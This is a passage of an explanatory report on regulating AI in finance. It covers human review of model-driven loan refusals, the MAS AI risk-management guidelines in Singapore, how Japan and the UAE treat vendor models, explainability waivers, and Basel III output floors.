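Rules for AI in finance often treat human review as the main protection against bad decisions. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board have questioned this approach and suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more.

An invented example shows why they might doubt it. A model refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly, and a loan officer reviews every refusal. An officer who has two minutes per file and sees only the score and the inputs overturns 20 refusals more or less at random. A different officer, given the same files, phones applicants about odd entries and also overturns 20.

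| | Hurried officer | Careful officer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals overturned | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 2 | 15 |
| Sound refusals overturned by mistake | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong refusals that stand | 98 | 85 |

The two officers have the same override rate, the figure a bank would most naturally report to its supervisor. To tell them apart, the bank has to either track how the 20 loans perform or slip test files with known errors into the officers' work. Even the careful officer leaves most of the model's mistakes uncorrected, so the bank would probably do more good by finding out why the model makes them.

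Holding a senior manager accountable for 100 wrong refusals gives that manager a reason to pay for better data, a safer cut-off or more time for reviewers. Accountability also works for card payments, where nobody can review the decision beforehand. But it doesn't help a person whose file contains an error and who needs someone with the power to correct it that week. Data protection law in both the EU and the UK keeps the right to have such a person review automated decisions, so a bank can't replace reviewers with an accountable manager.

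The AI Act requires that reviewers be able to understand the system's limits, ignore its output and stop it. They must also know about *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. A useful review needs these conditions, but a bank would still have to measure whether its reviewers catch mistakes.

### Singapore, Japan and the Emirates

Singapore has gone further than the UK in writing guidance specifically for AI. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on 13 November 2025 and issued them on 7 October 2026. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI and agents, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. The provisions on oversight and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027. Firms have until 7 October 2028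 to put in place controls over each system's life cycle and the skills to run them.

Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may tailor their approach to their risks. Tan's *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (2026) adds that boards should set the firm's appetite for AI risk, and that the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) will consult again in 2027 on further guidance for AI agents. MAS developed a handbook with 24 banks, insurers and other companies, and published it in March 2026 to help firms prepare.

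MAS proposed that firms rate each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how far the firm relies on it (Baker McKenzie, *Singapore*). The industry's main objection was about complexity. ASIFMA (2026), which represents securities firms in Asia, replied that complexity shouldn't be a primary driver of the rating. ASIFMA has a point about how much oversight a system needs, since a deep network that sorts internal emails is complex but nearly harmless. However, complexity still affects which kind of test a validator has to run.

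Japan's Financial Services Agency published principles for model risk management in November 2021, aimed at the country's most important banks. Like SS1/23, they deal with models in general, not AI in particular. The United Arab Emirates has issued model standards too. The countries differ most clearly over a vendor's model that the bank can't fully examine:

| Country | Approach to a vendor's model |
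|---|---|
| Japan | The bank may have to validate it with the best information available |
| United Arab Emirates | If the bank doesn't fully understand the model, it isn't fit for purpose |
| Singapore | The bank stays accountable for AI that others develop, operate or provide |

The first two entries come from Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, and the third from CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026).

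A bank in Japan that wanted to buy a pretrained network such as TabPFN-3 could test it on its own loans and record what it was unable to check. A bank in the Emirates might have to reject the network, because nobody fully understands how millions of weights produce a PD. The Emirati rule protects banks from suppliers who cite trade secrets to avoid explaining their models. Taken literally, it would also exclude networks that a bank could test thoroughly, and some that predict better than the models the bank understands.

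The rules also differ on a firm's responsibilities to the customers its models affect. Under Singapore's older principles on fairness and ethics, people should be able to ask about a decision made with AI, appeal against it and request a review. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, guidance on model risk generally doesn't cover these responsibilities.

### Less explanation in return for other safeguards

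Pérez-Cruz and colleagues call it ironic that, under guidance on model risk, a model that is hard to explain gets a high risk rating and therefore faces stricter demands for explanation, which it can't meet. Supervisors could require readable models for all important decisions, but banks would then have to give up any network that predicted better.

The paper proposes a limited waiver. A supervisor could accept a model that falls somewhat short of its standard for explanations if the model is "unambiguously and significantly better" than simpler ones. In return, the bank would have to add safeguards:

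- frequent tests, some by outsiders, of whether the model gives consistent results under varying conditions
- continuous monitoring of its output
- stronger control of data and more human oversight
- a *circuit breaker* that stops the model automatically in extreme or unexpected conditions.

Few of the networks in the credit benchmarks would clearly pass the performance test. Even TabPFN-3's lead over CatBoost may be too small to pass. Transaction foundation models have shown larger gains, but a supervisor would want to repeat their owners' tests. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues themselves cite a Canadian report's argument that complex models may not always predict better than readable ones.

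The safeguards also suit card fraud detection better than lending. A circuit breaker needs a quick signal, and a jump in declined card payments shows up within minutes, while loan defaults may take a year to appear. A lender could stop the model when applicants or scores start to look unusual, but this would miss a change in how the same kinds of borrowers repay. None of the four safeguards gives a refused applicant a reason, so a supervisor's waiver couldn't release a lender from the laws that require one.

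The paper also describes a more cautious arrangement that insurance supervisors have suggested, in which a firm could use the complex model only to challenge and fine-tune a traditional one. A bank, for example, might set the PD with a scorecard and use a network to find groups of borrowers whose risk the scorecard gets wrong. The bank would lose some accuracy but could still explain every estimate.

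For capital, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues suggest allowing complex models only for certain kinds of loan, or applying a stricter output floor to them. Once Basel III's output floor is fully phased in, a bank's total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard method would give. Suppose a bank's only assets are the €1 billion of mortgages in the earlier example, the standard method would require €32 million of capital, and a network estimates the PD at 1%. The 90% floor is an invented example of a stricter floor, and the amounts are in millions of euros.

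| Floor | Capital held | Shortfall if the PD is really 2% | Excess if 1% is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 11.2 | 0 |
| 72.5% | 23.2 | 8.1 | 3.1 |
| 90% | 28.8 | 2.5 | 8.7 |

The stricter floor removes most of the danger without anyone having to understand the network, but it also removes most of the bank's reason to build one. With a 90% floor, even a perfect model could save at most €3.2 million of capital compared with the standard method, and the bank would have to pay for development, validation and approval first. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues want to preserve the incentive to develop better risk models, but whether their compromise did so would depend on the level of the floor.
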